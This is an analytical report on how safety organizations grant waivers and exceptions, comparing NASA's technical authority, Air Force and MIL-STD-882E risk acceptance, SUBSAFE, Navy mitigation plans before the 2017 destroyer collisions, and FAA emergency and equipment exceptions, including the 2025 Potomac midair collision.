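A NASA team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a *formal dissent*. The two sides then write a joint document stating the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present the dispute orally and document it afterwards. Management's decision goes into the program's records, and a dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal level by level up to the administrator.

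If a program manager and a technical authority disagree about an action, the manager may "proceed at risk" while their superiors consider the dispute, as long as the next level of management knows. This is hard to reconcile with another principle in the 2007 slides, that a technical authority's rulings on its own requirements bind the program. A manager should not be able to ignore a refused waiver by calling it a dispute. But many disagreements are about whether a test result is good enough and involve no written requirement. In those cases, the launch might take place before the dissent reaches the administrator.

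The chief of safety and mission assurance could suspend any operation that presented an unacceptable risk. According to the slides, this power was meant for extreme cases, and technical authority did not reduce it.

### What the Columbia board recommended

NASA created its technical authorities because of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle program controlled both its engineering and its safety work, and decided for itself how much oversight it needed. In 1990 Congress's auditors had found that the safety offices at the field centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and the Board concluded that this was still a problem in 2003. The program had also accumulated thousands of waivers, many of which nobody had reviewed in ten years.

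In recommendation R7.5-1, as quoted in NASA's software handbook, the Board called for an independent technical engineering authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them." Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from technical standards. It would also own the hazard analyses, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

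The plan depended on this body being the only one that could grant waivers. If an independent office writes the standards but the program can waive them, the program decides what standard its hardware has to meet.

NASA at first followed the recommendation fairly closely. By early 2005 it had given the chief engineer independent technical authority. The chief engineer delegated this authority to engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or a discipline. By 2007 NASA had replaced the warrant holders with the present three authorities and routed engineering and safety decisions through the center directors.

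There was a practical case for this, since most of the engineers who know the hardware work at the centers, and a small group of warrant holders could hardly have known every system in detail. But centers depend on programs for work, so a center director has some interest in keeping a program on schedule. The program manager must also agree to the appointment of the program's engineering authority. The Board wanted a single body with no ties to cost and schedule. NASA instead has a network of independently funded officials who work alongside the programs every day. They probably hear about problems sooner than a separate body would, but they are also more exposed to pressure from the programs.

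In February 2026, NASA's independent safety advisory panel warned that technical authority was among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA's announcement of the panel's annual report. The panel wanted technical authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply standards consistently across programs, and have adequate resources and lasting support from NASA's leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. It worried that staff losses, leadership changes and budget uncertainty would weaken oversight while NASA's commercial partnerships became more complex.

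Three months later, NASA (2026) announced a reorganization in which the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer, and the mission directorates would report directly to the administrator. NASA said this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions." It may, because the chief engineer now holds one of the agency's highest posts and the directorate heads do not report to him.

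However, under the 2024 rules the associate administrator approves the agreements that commit NASA to each program. If Kshatriya still has that job, the same person approves a program's goals and hears engineers' appeals about how to meet them. The merger also removes a level of appeal, since an engineer who loses before the chief engineer can no longer appeal to a separate associate administrator. The chief of safety and mission assurance is still a separate official, but the safety standard lets applicants appeal that official's refusals to the associate administrator, so those appeals would now go to the chief engineer. A deputy will presumably do some of the work, and in October NASA (2026) named the astronaut Christina Koch acting deputy.

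### The Air Force's tiers

The Air Force decides in advance how senior a person must be to waive each requirement. Its manual *Publishing Processes and Procedures* (2023) calls for a tier number after each requirement that applies to its units, based on the harm that breaking the requirement could cause.

Tier 0 requirements come from outside the Air Force, for example from a statute or the Department of Defense, and only the outside authority can waive them. Breaching a tier 1 requirement would create a strong risk of death, injury or mission failure. The commander of a major command, usually a three- or four-star general, can waive it, but only if the official who approved the publication agrees. Breaching a tier 2 requirement would create a moderate risk, and the same commander can waive it without that official's agreement. Breaching a tier 3 requirement would create a relatively remote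 risk, and a wing commander, who typically runs a base with a few thousand people, can waive it.

A squadron can see from the tier whom it has to ask, while applicants at NASA may have to trace a requirement through several documents to find out. But the tier is based on how dangerous a breach generally is, not on the particular breach, so postponing an inspection by a day needs the same signature as postponing it by a year.

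The Air Force also relies mainly on seniority, whereas NASA relies on independence. The commander who waives a tier 2 or tier 3 requirement is responsible for the mission that the requirement is delaying. Seniority helps, since a general with dozens of units has less at stake in any one sortie than the squadron that wants to fly it. But only waivers in the top two tiers need the agreement of someone outside the chain of command.

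### Accepting a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E (2012), the Department of Defense's system safety standard, covers hazards rather than requirements. Even if a design complies with every rule, someone must accept the remaining hazards before the military exposes people to them. The more dangerous the hazard, the more senior that person must be.

A program gives each hazard a severity category. A *catastrophic* hazard could cause death or permanent total disability. A *critical* one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in the hospital, a *marginal* one could cost someone a day or more of work, and a *negligible* one would do less harm. The categories also cover financial and environmental damage. The program then estimates the probability that the hazard will cause a mishap during the life of an item, such as one aircraft. The standard combines severity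 and probability in a matrix, shown here with the example probabilities from its appendix.

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
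| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The department's acquisition policy specifies who can accept each level of risk. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

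In a hypothetical case, a hydraulic line on a transport aircraft rubs against a bundle of wires, and a leak could start a fire in flight. The fire could kill the crew, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic. Engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance of such a fire during each aircraft's life, which makes its probability occasional. The risk is therefore high, and only the acquisition executive can accept it. If the service has 400 of these aircraft, the probability of at least one such fire is about 55 percent.

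The program then moves the wires and puts a protective sleeve around the line. The estimate falls to 1 in 20,000 for each aircraft, which makes the probability of at least one fire in the fleet about 2 percent. The hazard is still catastrophic but its probability is now remote, so the risk is classed as serious. The program executive officer can accept a serious risk if the users' representative concurs. The program manager could accept the risk alone only if the estimate fell below 1 in a million.

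This example also shows the method's weaknesses. The "remote" band is so wide that a 1 in 2,000 hazard needs the same signature as a 1 in 900,000 hazard. But a slightly lower estimate can move the decision from the executive officer to the program manager and remove the need for the users to concur. The program office is responsible for the estimate and has an interest in a low one. On a new aircraft, nobody has enough experience to check a figure of one in a million.

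For software, the standard uses the degree of control the software has over the hazard instead of the probability of failure, which nobody can reliably derive from historical data. That control and the severity of the hazard together determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do. If they have not done this work for the most critical software, the program must record the risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the work or seek acceptance of a high risk. This is a sensible default because a program cannot get a lower rating by leaving out the tests.

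The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Designing out the hazard comes first, and procedures, training, warning signs and protective equipment come last. Boeing's plan for the 737 MAX 7, which relied on pilots remembering to switch off the anti-ice system, would have ranked last.

### The Navy's submarine safety program

The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, grants few waivers. The Navy started it in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The program covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the systems that bring it back to the surface if flooding begins.

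Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for ship design at the Naval Sea Systems Command, told Congress in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organizations including the Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, and its nuclear reactor program. It found that NASA and SUBSAFE both had clearly documented requirements, but that NASA's were "more easily waived." To adjust a requirement, a submarine program manager needed approval from both the organization with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verified compliance. The shuttle program manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule, while SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. The reactor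 program also recorded the reasons for every technical requirement, which must make it easier to judge whether a requirement can safely be waived.

The Board concluded that an independent technical authority should control the process of setting and waiving technical requirements, with as much say as the program managers. Its evidence is suggestive but not strong. It looked for what three organizations with good safety records had in common, but did not look for independent authorities that had failed. It also cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches that the Aerospace Corporation had verified, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Some of that difference could be due to the rockets and customers rather than the verification. The Board acknowledged that the organizations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission.

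The Board also described SUBSAFE's requirements as "achievable," which may explain the program's strictness as much as the independence of its approvers does. The Navy can refuse nearly every request for relief from a requirement that a ship can meet with good work in a reasonable time, because the shipyard will do the work. Refusing relief from a requirement nobody can meet stops the whole operation, so managers come under pressure to grant waivers routinely and workers are tempted to break the rule silently.

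The shuttle's specifications did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the tank on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. If NASA had enforced that requirement as strictly as the Navy enforces SUBSAFE, the shuttle could not have flown until engineers had redesigned the tank or changed the orbiter to withstand the impacts. Grounding the shuttle might have been the right decision, but a new approving authority would not by itself have made the requirement achievable.

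The Navy also had an alternative to waivers for submarines that did not meet requirements. It limited their depth and maneuvers until they were independently recertified, so they could stay in service under conditions where a leak would be less dangerous. NASA had no equivalent for the shuttle, because every flight required a full launch and reentry.

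## Conditions and end dates in US Navy mitigation plans before the 2017 collisions

An authority that grants relief from a rule usually attaches conditions, as the Navy did when it kept uncertified submarines in service but limited their depth. The conditions should keep the risk tolerable while the relief lasts and make sure the relief ends.

A full set of conditions includes a compensating measure, an owner, an end date and a plan to return to compliance. The FAA's 2009 terms for Southwest's unapproved hinge fittings had all four, with weekly inspections as the compensating measure.

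A compensating measure reduces the risk while the rule is still unmet. A plan to return to compliance is easily mistaken for one, but it reduces the risk only once somebody has carried it out. An end date has little force unless passing it has a consequence, normally that the activity stops until the authority grants more time. The owner also needs the power to do what the conditions require. The US Navy's arrangements for its warships in Japan were weak on all these points in the years before two of those warships collided with merchant ships in 2017.

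### What the captain had to write

The Navy certifies a warship's crew in about 22 areas, from navigation and seamanship to air defense and missile strikes. Trainers watch the crew perform set exercises, and the certification lasts for a limited time. Ships based in the United States follow a 36-month cycle in which they undergo maintenance, train, certify and deploy. Ships based in Japan had a 24-month cycle without a separate training phase. The Navy treated them as ready for missions whenever they were not in major maintenance, and they had to fit training in between operations.

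If a Japan-based ship's certification expired and the ship could not quickly regain it, the ship had to produce a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which Admiral Philip Davidson led after the collisions, describes what the plan had to contain. The captain had to explain what prevented certification and what risks the ship would run without it. The captain also had to propose ways to reduce those risks, such as extra oversight or personnel borrowed from another ship, and explain how the ship would complete the certification. Headquarters would then decide, based on the plan, how to use the ship.

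According to the *Comprehensive Review*, lapses that called for a plan should have been rare. If one destroyer out of eleven has a lapsed air defense certification, the fleet can send another on air defense missions while the first trains. But if most of the destroyers have lapses, there may be no certified ship to send, and every ship that stops to train adds to the load on the others.

### From 93 percent to 62 percent

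The share of certifications completed among the Japan-based ships fell from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. By the time of the *Comprehensive Review*, nearly every ship had at least one lapsed certification, and a mitigation plan covered each case.

The ships had too little time to train. Cruisers and destroyers assigned to the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Demand for missile defense and a visible American presence had grown, and the requests came from several sources that nobody ranked, so "every task was a priority." Maintenance also overran, partly because the shipyard's workload had grown faster than its capacity. The Seventh Fleet held no scheduling conferences after November 2016.

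In May 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the cruisers and destroyers in Japan had no dedicated training periods. John Pendleton, who led this work, later told senators that crews trained when they could, which the Navy called training "on the margins." GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017), published after the collisions, reported that 37 percent of these crews' certifications had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share in the 2015 report. The Defense Department had agreed with the GAO's recommendations, but it had implemented only one of eleven from the GAO's recent work on the fleet.

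*Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020), the record of a September 2017 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, explains how the GAO got its percentages. Pendleton's staff drew a grid of 11 ships and 22 certification areas, with lapsed certifications in red. Red squares made up 7 percent of the grid in January 2015 and 37 percent, or about 90 certifications, in mid-2017. The Navy's own figures imply almost the same rise, although they cover slightly different dates and ships. The Navy told the committee that it had approved 45 mitigation plans for these ships since January 2015. If every lapse had a plan, many plans must have covered several certifications.

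The Navy warned the senators that such percentages can mislead, because certifications on ships based outside Japan expire by design when the ships enter maintenance, and the crews earn them again before they deploy. In October 2017, 21.5 percent of certifications had expired on its Atlantic ships and 31.3 percent on its Pacific ships outside Japan. These rates look nearly as bad as Japan's, but only one of the lapses was on a deployed ship. The Navy's point is fair, and it makes the figures for ships based in Japan more worrying, because the Navy was sending those ships to sea with expired certifications.

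### Rescheduling as a safety measure

In almost every mitigation plan for the ships in Yokosuka, Japan, the captain blamed the lapsed certifications on too little time for training and listed rescheduling the training as the mitigation. The *Comprehensive Review* concluded that the process had become "an administrative acknowledgement of the expired certifications," without real evaluation of the risk.

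Rescheduling is a plan to return to compliance, but the captains were offering it as a compensating measure. Suppose a destroyer's certification in communications expires in March and the captain moves the training to September. For six months the ship sails with the same crew and the same weakness as it would without a plan. A compensating measure would reduce the risk during those months, for example by putting an experienced officer from the squadron on board or keeping the ship out of crowded waters at night.

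The September date would also have been unreliable. The captain owned the plan, but the fleet set the ship's schedule, and its demands had caused the crew to miss training. In the 2016 fiscal year, the Navy moved, cancelled or shortened 10 of 18 planned maintenance periods for these ships. Training was no better protected, and Pendleton said that some of the lapses in the GAO's 2017 count were two or more years old. Ships evidently still went to sea after the dates in their captains' plans had passed.

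The Navy had an effective measure for some missing certifications. Admiral John Richardson, then its most senior officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that commanders did not assign a ship to a mission in an advanced kind of warfare if it lacked the certification for it. Like the depth limit for submarines, this keeps a crew out of situations for which it has not proved its skill. But it does not work for basic skills such as seamanship, which a crew needs whenever it leaves port. Richardson acknowledged that lapses became a serious concern when they affected these fundamentals.

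### Who gave permission?

The Navy's leaders disagreed on whether the mitigation plans were waivers. Richardson's prepared statement for the hearing referred to "waivers for ships whose certification has expired." In written answers afterwards, the Navy said that it never waived certifications and that a plan only documented when a ship would regain its certification.

If a mitigation plan was only a timetable and not a waiver, approving it did not settle whether the ship should sail. The Seventh Fleet's commander in effect made that decision by assigning missions to uncertified ships. The *Comprehensive Review* found that he and his staff did so without fully understanding the ships' condition and relied too heavily on a plan having been accepted. Each captain then had to carry out the mission with whatever precautions he or she thought fit, so everyone involved could assume that someone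 else had judged the danger.

It is unclear who approved the plans. In most of its written answers, the Navy named either the ship's immediate superior, usually a squadron commander, or the commander of the Pacific surface force. In another answer it named the operational commander, who directs the ships' missions. Senator Claire McCaskill asked whether the Navy's most senior leaders had regularly received reports on ships' certifications before the collisions, and if not, why not. The Navy did not answer her question and instead described who had begun approving plans after the collisions. Richardson had already conceded at the hearing that the decline should have come to the leadership's attention "more urgently before now."

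The approvers also had reasons to think that the lapses were harmless. Richardson compared an expired certification to an expired driver's license, which does not mean that the holder has forgotten how to drive. Admiral Bill Moran, his deputy, had assumed that the ships in Japan had the most proficient crews in the Navy because they were always operating. But unlike a driver who practices the same skills every day, a crew might seldom do some of the things the exercises tested, and frequent missions left it tired and with little time to correct its mistakes. Richardson still said that if the certification meant anything, "then we've got to do the damn certification."

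### The collisions of the Fitzgerald and the McCain

The destroyer Fitzgerald was crossing a congested sea lane at night on June 17, 2017. The bridge team did not distinguish between two merchant vessels that were close together, or use all available means to calculate how near they would pass. Sailors in the combat information center, a windowless room where a second team tracks traffic, were inattentive and unaware of several nearby ships. The officer in charge of the bridge recognized the danger late, and the ship began to respond only 30 seconds before the container ship ACX Crystal struck its side.

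The destroyer John S. McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait before dawn on August 21. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman reported that it had failed, although nothing was wrong with it. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which tightened an unintended turn to the left. The ship crossed in front of the merchant vessel Alnic MC, which hit it.

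The two collisions killed 17 sailors. The *Comprehensive Review* lists poor seamanship, poor watchkeeping and failures of leadership on board as the direct causes, and does not list faulty equipment. It also covers two earlier accidents that year, a grounding and a collision with a fishing vessel. The evidence is mixed on whether these ships had accidents because they lacked certifications. The table below shows which certifications had lapsed by the time of each accident, based on a list the Navy gave the Senate Armed Services Committee.

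| Ship | Accident in 2017 | Based in Japan | Lapsed certifications | Seamanship | Surface warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antietam | Grounding, January 31 | Yes | 14 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Lake Champlain | Collision, May 9 | No | 3 | Current | Current |
| Fitzgerald | Collision, June 17 | Yes | 15 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| John S. McCain | Collision, August 21 | Yes | 10 | Current | Lapsed |

The Navy's accounts do not fully match. Another of its answers implies that the McCain had seven lapsed certifications on August 1, three weeks before the collision. The *Comprehensive Review* states that none of the four ships had a current certification in surface warfare (fighting other ships), and that the Antietam's seamanship certification was current when it ran aground. Some certifications may have expired between counts, but the discrepancies suggest that headquarters did not reliably know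 which skills its crews had demonstrated.

All four ships held the navigation certification, which seems the most relevant. It did not prevent their accidents because its exercises did not test how well a crew tracked and avoided other ships, used its radar or handled a steering failure. The exercises did include anchoring at a precise spot, but the Antietam still ran aground while anchoring in Tokyo Bay. When trainers assessed the Fitzgerald's navigation in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations in most of the exercises but did not mention the pattern in their summary.

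The Fitzgerald's lapsed seamanship certification probably made little difference to its collision either, because the exercises covered tasks such as recovering a person overboard and mooring to a buoy. The surface warfare certification is more likely to have mattered, because its more advanced exercises required the bridge and the combat information center to work together, which the Fitzgerald's two teams failed to do. The *Comprehensive Review* found that this certification had lapsed 9 to 17 months earlier, and that the Navy had therefore lost a chance to make up for weaknesses in the basic exercises. Certifications in medical support or cruise missiles had no plausible connection with either collision.

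The lapses and the poor seamanship more likely had a common cause, since a crew with no time to earn its certifications also has little time to practice handling steering failures or learn from its mistakes. The Lake Champlain is a reason for caution because its bridge team was inexperienced even though the ship was outside the Japanese system. It had also completed the exercises for all three of its lapsed certifications and needed only to send sailors to the required schools. Four accidents are too few to separate the effects of lapsed certifications from those of fatigue, staff shortages and bad decisions at the time.

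The mitigation plans help to explain why the ships were at sea without full certification, because they made ships appear continuously available. If headquarters had taken the Fitzgerald's 15 lapses as a sign that the crew had not trained, it might have kept the ship in port or put an experienced officer on its bridge. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the collision. The finding that the plans lacked substance is much firmer, because the reviewers based it on what the captains had written, and it would hold even if the ships had come home safely.

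On the McCain, the captain also took an informal precaution that failed. The executive officer and the navigator had recommended posting the sea and anchor detail, a larger team that handles a ship in confined waters, at 5:00 in the morning. The captain chose 6:00 so that the crew could rest, and stayed on the bridge to compensate. The collision happened at about 5:24. The captain's presence added experience but did not replace the extra trained sailors. Three of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from the Antietam to gain time at sea, although a mitigation plan could also propose borrowing sailors. The ship's records showed two of them as qualified from the day they arrived, without anyone checking that they could do their jobs on the McCain.

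### Cancelling the plans

The *Comprehensive Review* recommended cancelling every existing mitigation plan until the Navy had assessed the ships. Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the Pacific Fleet, cancelled them all and required his own approval for any new ones. By the time the Navy sent its written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he had approved no new plans, and ships could take on only missions they were certified for. The Navy had cleared one ship for a single type of mission, and another was training full time and unavailable for operations.

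The assessments covered navigation, propulsion, steering, communications and damage control (Naval Surface Force Pacific Fleet, 2017). Inspectors found 15 of the 18 ships in Japan ready for sea, and the Navy immediately sidelined the other three for training and maintenance, according to the U.S. Navy's progress report on its reforms, *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019). The result partly supports Richardson's comparison with a driver's license, since nearly every ship had a lapsed certification and most were still fit to sail. But three ships were not fit, and headquarters had not learned this from the mitigation plans.

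The Navy also separated preparing the ships from using them. It set up a new command in Japan, the Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to oversee their maintenance, training and certification. This change fits the problem, because a single commander had previously balanced the need to train ships against the demand for missions. Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who later led the surface force, credited the new command with much of an improvement in readiness, as Seapower's *Navy Surface Chief* reported, though he was describing his own organization's performance.

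By February 2019, the U.S. Navy said it had eliminated the mitigation plans. A four-star fleet commander now had to be notified of operations outside the surface force commander's guidance. This was looser than Swift's 2017 rule, which required the fleet commander to approve a plan. A commander who is notified can object but does not have to sign anything or decide whether the precautions are good enough, though they cannot later claim not to have known.

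According to the same progress report, the Navy had increased the time set aside for maintaining the ships in Japan by 30 percent and scheduled a required training period after each maintenance period. This reform may matter more than the level of approval. The GAO had recommended dedicated training time in 2015, and the captains had repeatedly blamed their lapses on the lack of it in their plans.

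## Emergency departures and standing exceptions

Aviation rules allow two kinds of departure without a request. In an emergency, such as smoke in the cockpit, a pilot has no time to ask for relief and may act first and explain afterwards. For common problems that regulators can foresee, such as a broken gauge, a *standing exception* gives permission in advance to anyone who meets its terms. Without these exceptions, airlines would have to petition the FAA each time and cancel many flights.

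### Emergencies

The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot break any of the FAA's general flight rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency." It also makes the pilot the final authority on the aircraft's operation. The pilot must send the FAA a written report of the departure if the agency asks for one.

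If smoke fills the cockpit of an airliner at 30,000 feet, the crew can descend at once without waiting for a controller to clear the altitudes below, and can exceed the 250-knot speed limit that normally applies under 10,000 feet. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), part of its manual for pilots, a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance in an emergency must notify the controller as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. Notifying the controller allows them to move other aircraft out of the way.

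In other settings, asking permission first is useful because the approving authority has time to examine the request and less of a stake in the answer. When there is smoke in the cockpit, nobody has that time, and the crew knows more about the smoke than the controller does. The crew also has little reason to understate the danger, because they share it. Drone pilots have the same authority to deviate from the rules in an emergency, under the eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*. They do not share the danger, but they too may have only seconds to choose between breaking a rule and hitting someone.

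The wording rules out most abuse. Southwest could not have used the clause for its 46 overdue aircraft in 2007, because it could have kept them on the ground. Smoke justifies a fast descent and a landing at the nearest airport, but not taking off again with the fault unrepaired. The FAA can often check a pilot's account against radar data and cockpit recordings, and it can penalize the pilot if the evidence does not support it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that hears pilots' appeals against such penalties, has refused the emergency defense to pilots whose own carelessness created the emergency.

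Airline captains who break a rule in an emergency must send a report within ten days of returning to their home base, whether or not the FAA asks. Private pilots must report only if asked, so a private pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency that no controller notices may leave no record. That gap is probably worth accepting, since a pilot who worries about paperwork may hesitate when seconds matter.

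Airlines can decide in advance how pilots should respond to some predictable emergencies. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and can instruct the pilot to climb or descend. In its manual, quoted in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), PSA Airlines told pilots to obey such an instruction promptly even if it contradicted the controller.

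### Flying with broken equipment

An airliner has thousands of parts, and on many flights at least one is broken. US rules generally require an aircraft's installed instruments and equipment to work, so without an exception a minor failure could ground it. A *minimum equipment list* specifies which items may be broken at takeoff, how long they may stay broken, and what precautions are required.

The FAA publishes a master list for each type of airliner. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves it. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work.

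A Boeing 737 has two air conditioning packs, which supply the cabin with pressurized air, and either can do the job alone. If one fails, the list typically lets the aircraft keep flying for ten days, provided it stays at or below 25,000 feet, well below its usual cruising altitude. The limit protects the people on board if the remaining pack also fails. At 35,000 feet, a person who loses cabin pressure may stay alert for only 30 to 60 seconds. At 25,000 feet, that time is about three to five minutes, and the pilots have less far to descend to air that everyone can breathe.

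If a pilot reports the pack failure on March 3, mechanics confirm it, record it in the aircraft's logbook and put a label beside the switch. The dispatcher plans a lower route and loads more fuel, because jets burn more at lower altitudes. The captain sees the entry before the flight and can still refuse the aircraft. The day of the report does not count, so the airline must fix the pack by the end of March 13 or stop flying the aircraft.

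The altitude limit protects passengers starting with the first flight, whereas the Navy's captains offered only a new training date as mitigation. It also makes the airline burn more fuel on every trip, which gives the airline a reason to make the repair before the deadline. Other items have deadlines of three days or 120 days, depending on how much they matter, and a few have their own limits. The FAA allows some airlines to extend a three-day or ten-day deadline once on their own authority, but they must notify the agency within 24 hours.

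Minimum equipment lists deal mostly with one item at a time, so the captain and dispatcher have to judge whether two permitted faults are dangerous together. The master list can also turn out to be wrong. Airlines could dispatch the 737 MAX with an anti-ice valve locked open until the FAA's 2023 order on overheating inlets.

### Military aircraft that do not broadcast their position

Since January 2020, aircraft in most controlled US airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Air traffic controllers receive the signal, and so can other aircraft if they have the matching receiver, ADS-B In, which the FAA does not require.

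The rule lets the FAA authorize an aircraft on a "sensitive government mission" to turn off its ADS-B broadcast. McKenny (2026), the investigator who led the NTSB's work on helicopter operations, explained in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that transmitting could compromise operational security. The Army's 12th Aviation Battalion, based near Washington, has such missions. It would help keep the government running in a crisis, and anyone with a cheap receiver can log its helicopters' ADS-B signals and learn where they go.

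The battalion's parent brigade applied the exception broadly. Its procedures required crews on sensitive missions to use older transponder modes, which reply to radar without broadcasting a position, and not to change modes in flight. Sensitive missions included training flights to mission sites and flights along mission routes. This had some logic, since repeated training flights would reveal the same places as a real mission, but it meant that a routine test of a pilot's skills could qualify.

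The battalion's crews probably used the exception routinely, given how much training the brigade counted as sensitive, but the fleet data do not show on what share of flights they used it. The NTSB found that 8 of the battalion's 25 helicopters had no recent history of broadcasting because their transponders were set incorrectly. All nine of its newer UH-60M helicopters had broadcast recently, so crews did not keep the system off on every flight.

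### The collision of January 2025

On the night of January 29, 2025, one of the battalion's Black Hawks collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) called it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The helicopter was flying one pilot's annual evaluation. The military considered the flight sensitive because of its route and landing sites, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast.

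The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, and its failures to regularly review routes and available data and to act on recommendations to reduce the collision risk. The probable cause also included the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to see and avoid another aircraft.

The NTSB named three further causes. The helicopter crew did not apply visual separation effectively. The tower team, which had no process for assessing risk in real time, lost situation awareness and performed worse under the high workload of combined helicopter and airplane control. The Army had failed to ensure that pilots knew the effects of altimeter error tolerances, so the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude.

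The contributing factors were:

- the limitations of the traffic warning systems on both aircraft;
- an unsustainable arrival rate at the airport, growing traffic with a changing mix of aircraft, and airline scheduling practices;
- the Army's lack of a fully implemented safety management system;
- the FAA's failure to implement earlier NTSB recommendations, including on ADS-B In, and to follow its own safety management system;
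- the absence of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

The exception for sensitive missions does not appear among the causes or the contributing factors. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the analysis that the NTSB's chairwoman submitted to Congress, concluded that the lack of ADS-B Out "did not contribute to this accident." Radar was tracking the helicopter, and a broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's conflict alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its crew would not have received the signal. If the jet had carried a receiver, the crew still might not have needed the helicopter's own broadcast, because ground stations can relay the positions of aircraft that radar is tracking.

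The crew had apparently tried to broadcast. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to the mode that should have turned ADS-B Out on, contrary to the brigade's procedures. It did not transmit because two settings were wrong, and at least one had probably been wrong since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. Seven other helicopters had stopped broadcasting between May and December 2023 because of one of the same errors. The check after installation had missed the fault on the accident helicopter, and the Army had no recurring inspection that would have caught it. The exception probably made the fault easier to miss, because a helicopter not broadcasting due to a fault looked the same as one not broadcasting due to a sensitive mission.

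Visual separation, which the NTSB did find causal, resembles a standing exception. Radar rules near the airport require 1.5 miles of lateral or 500 feet of vertical separation between a helicopter and an airliner, but these minimums no longer apply once a pilot reports the other aircraft in sight and the controller approves visual separation. The Black Hawk's instructor pilot requested it twice in the last two minutes. The first request came so quickly after the controller's warning that the NTSB took it for a rote response, made without identifying the jet. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 encounters in which airplanes and helicopters on two of the local routes came within 500 feet of each other, so the FAA could have seen how small the separation had become.

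### Terms, time limits and counting

The equipment list and the ADS-B exception both give permission in advance, but on very different terms. An airline needs the FAA's approval to add an item to its list, whereas the Army brigade wrote its own definition of a sensitive mission and left it open-ended, stating that such missions were "not limited to" the examples it listed.

The time limits differ too. An airliner with a broken TCAS can normally fly for only three days before the airline must repair it, while an Army helicopter could go without broadcasting for as long as its unit considered its flights sensitive. A May 2024 agreement between the FAA and the Defense Department provided for a review every three years and required the department to list the types of aircraft that would not carry the broadcasting equipment at all. That list does not show how often crews switch the equipment off.

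When an airline defers a repair under its equipment list, it records the repair in a logbook with a deadline, so an inspector can see that the same pack has failed three times in a month. A unit that checked a similar record of its helicopters' broadcasts would have noticed that one helicopter had sent nothing for two years, whatever the reason.

### Changes since the collision

The FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts in March 2025. In April the Army ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders, including whether ADS-B Out worked. It later issued instructions on recurring maintenance, which the NTSB was still evaluating when it finished its report. The NTSB also asked the armed services to let crews turn on ADS-B Out in flight. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported in October that the Army's investigation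 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management." *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Army had planned to resume helicopter training around the airport in December 2026 but agreed to wait.

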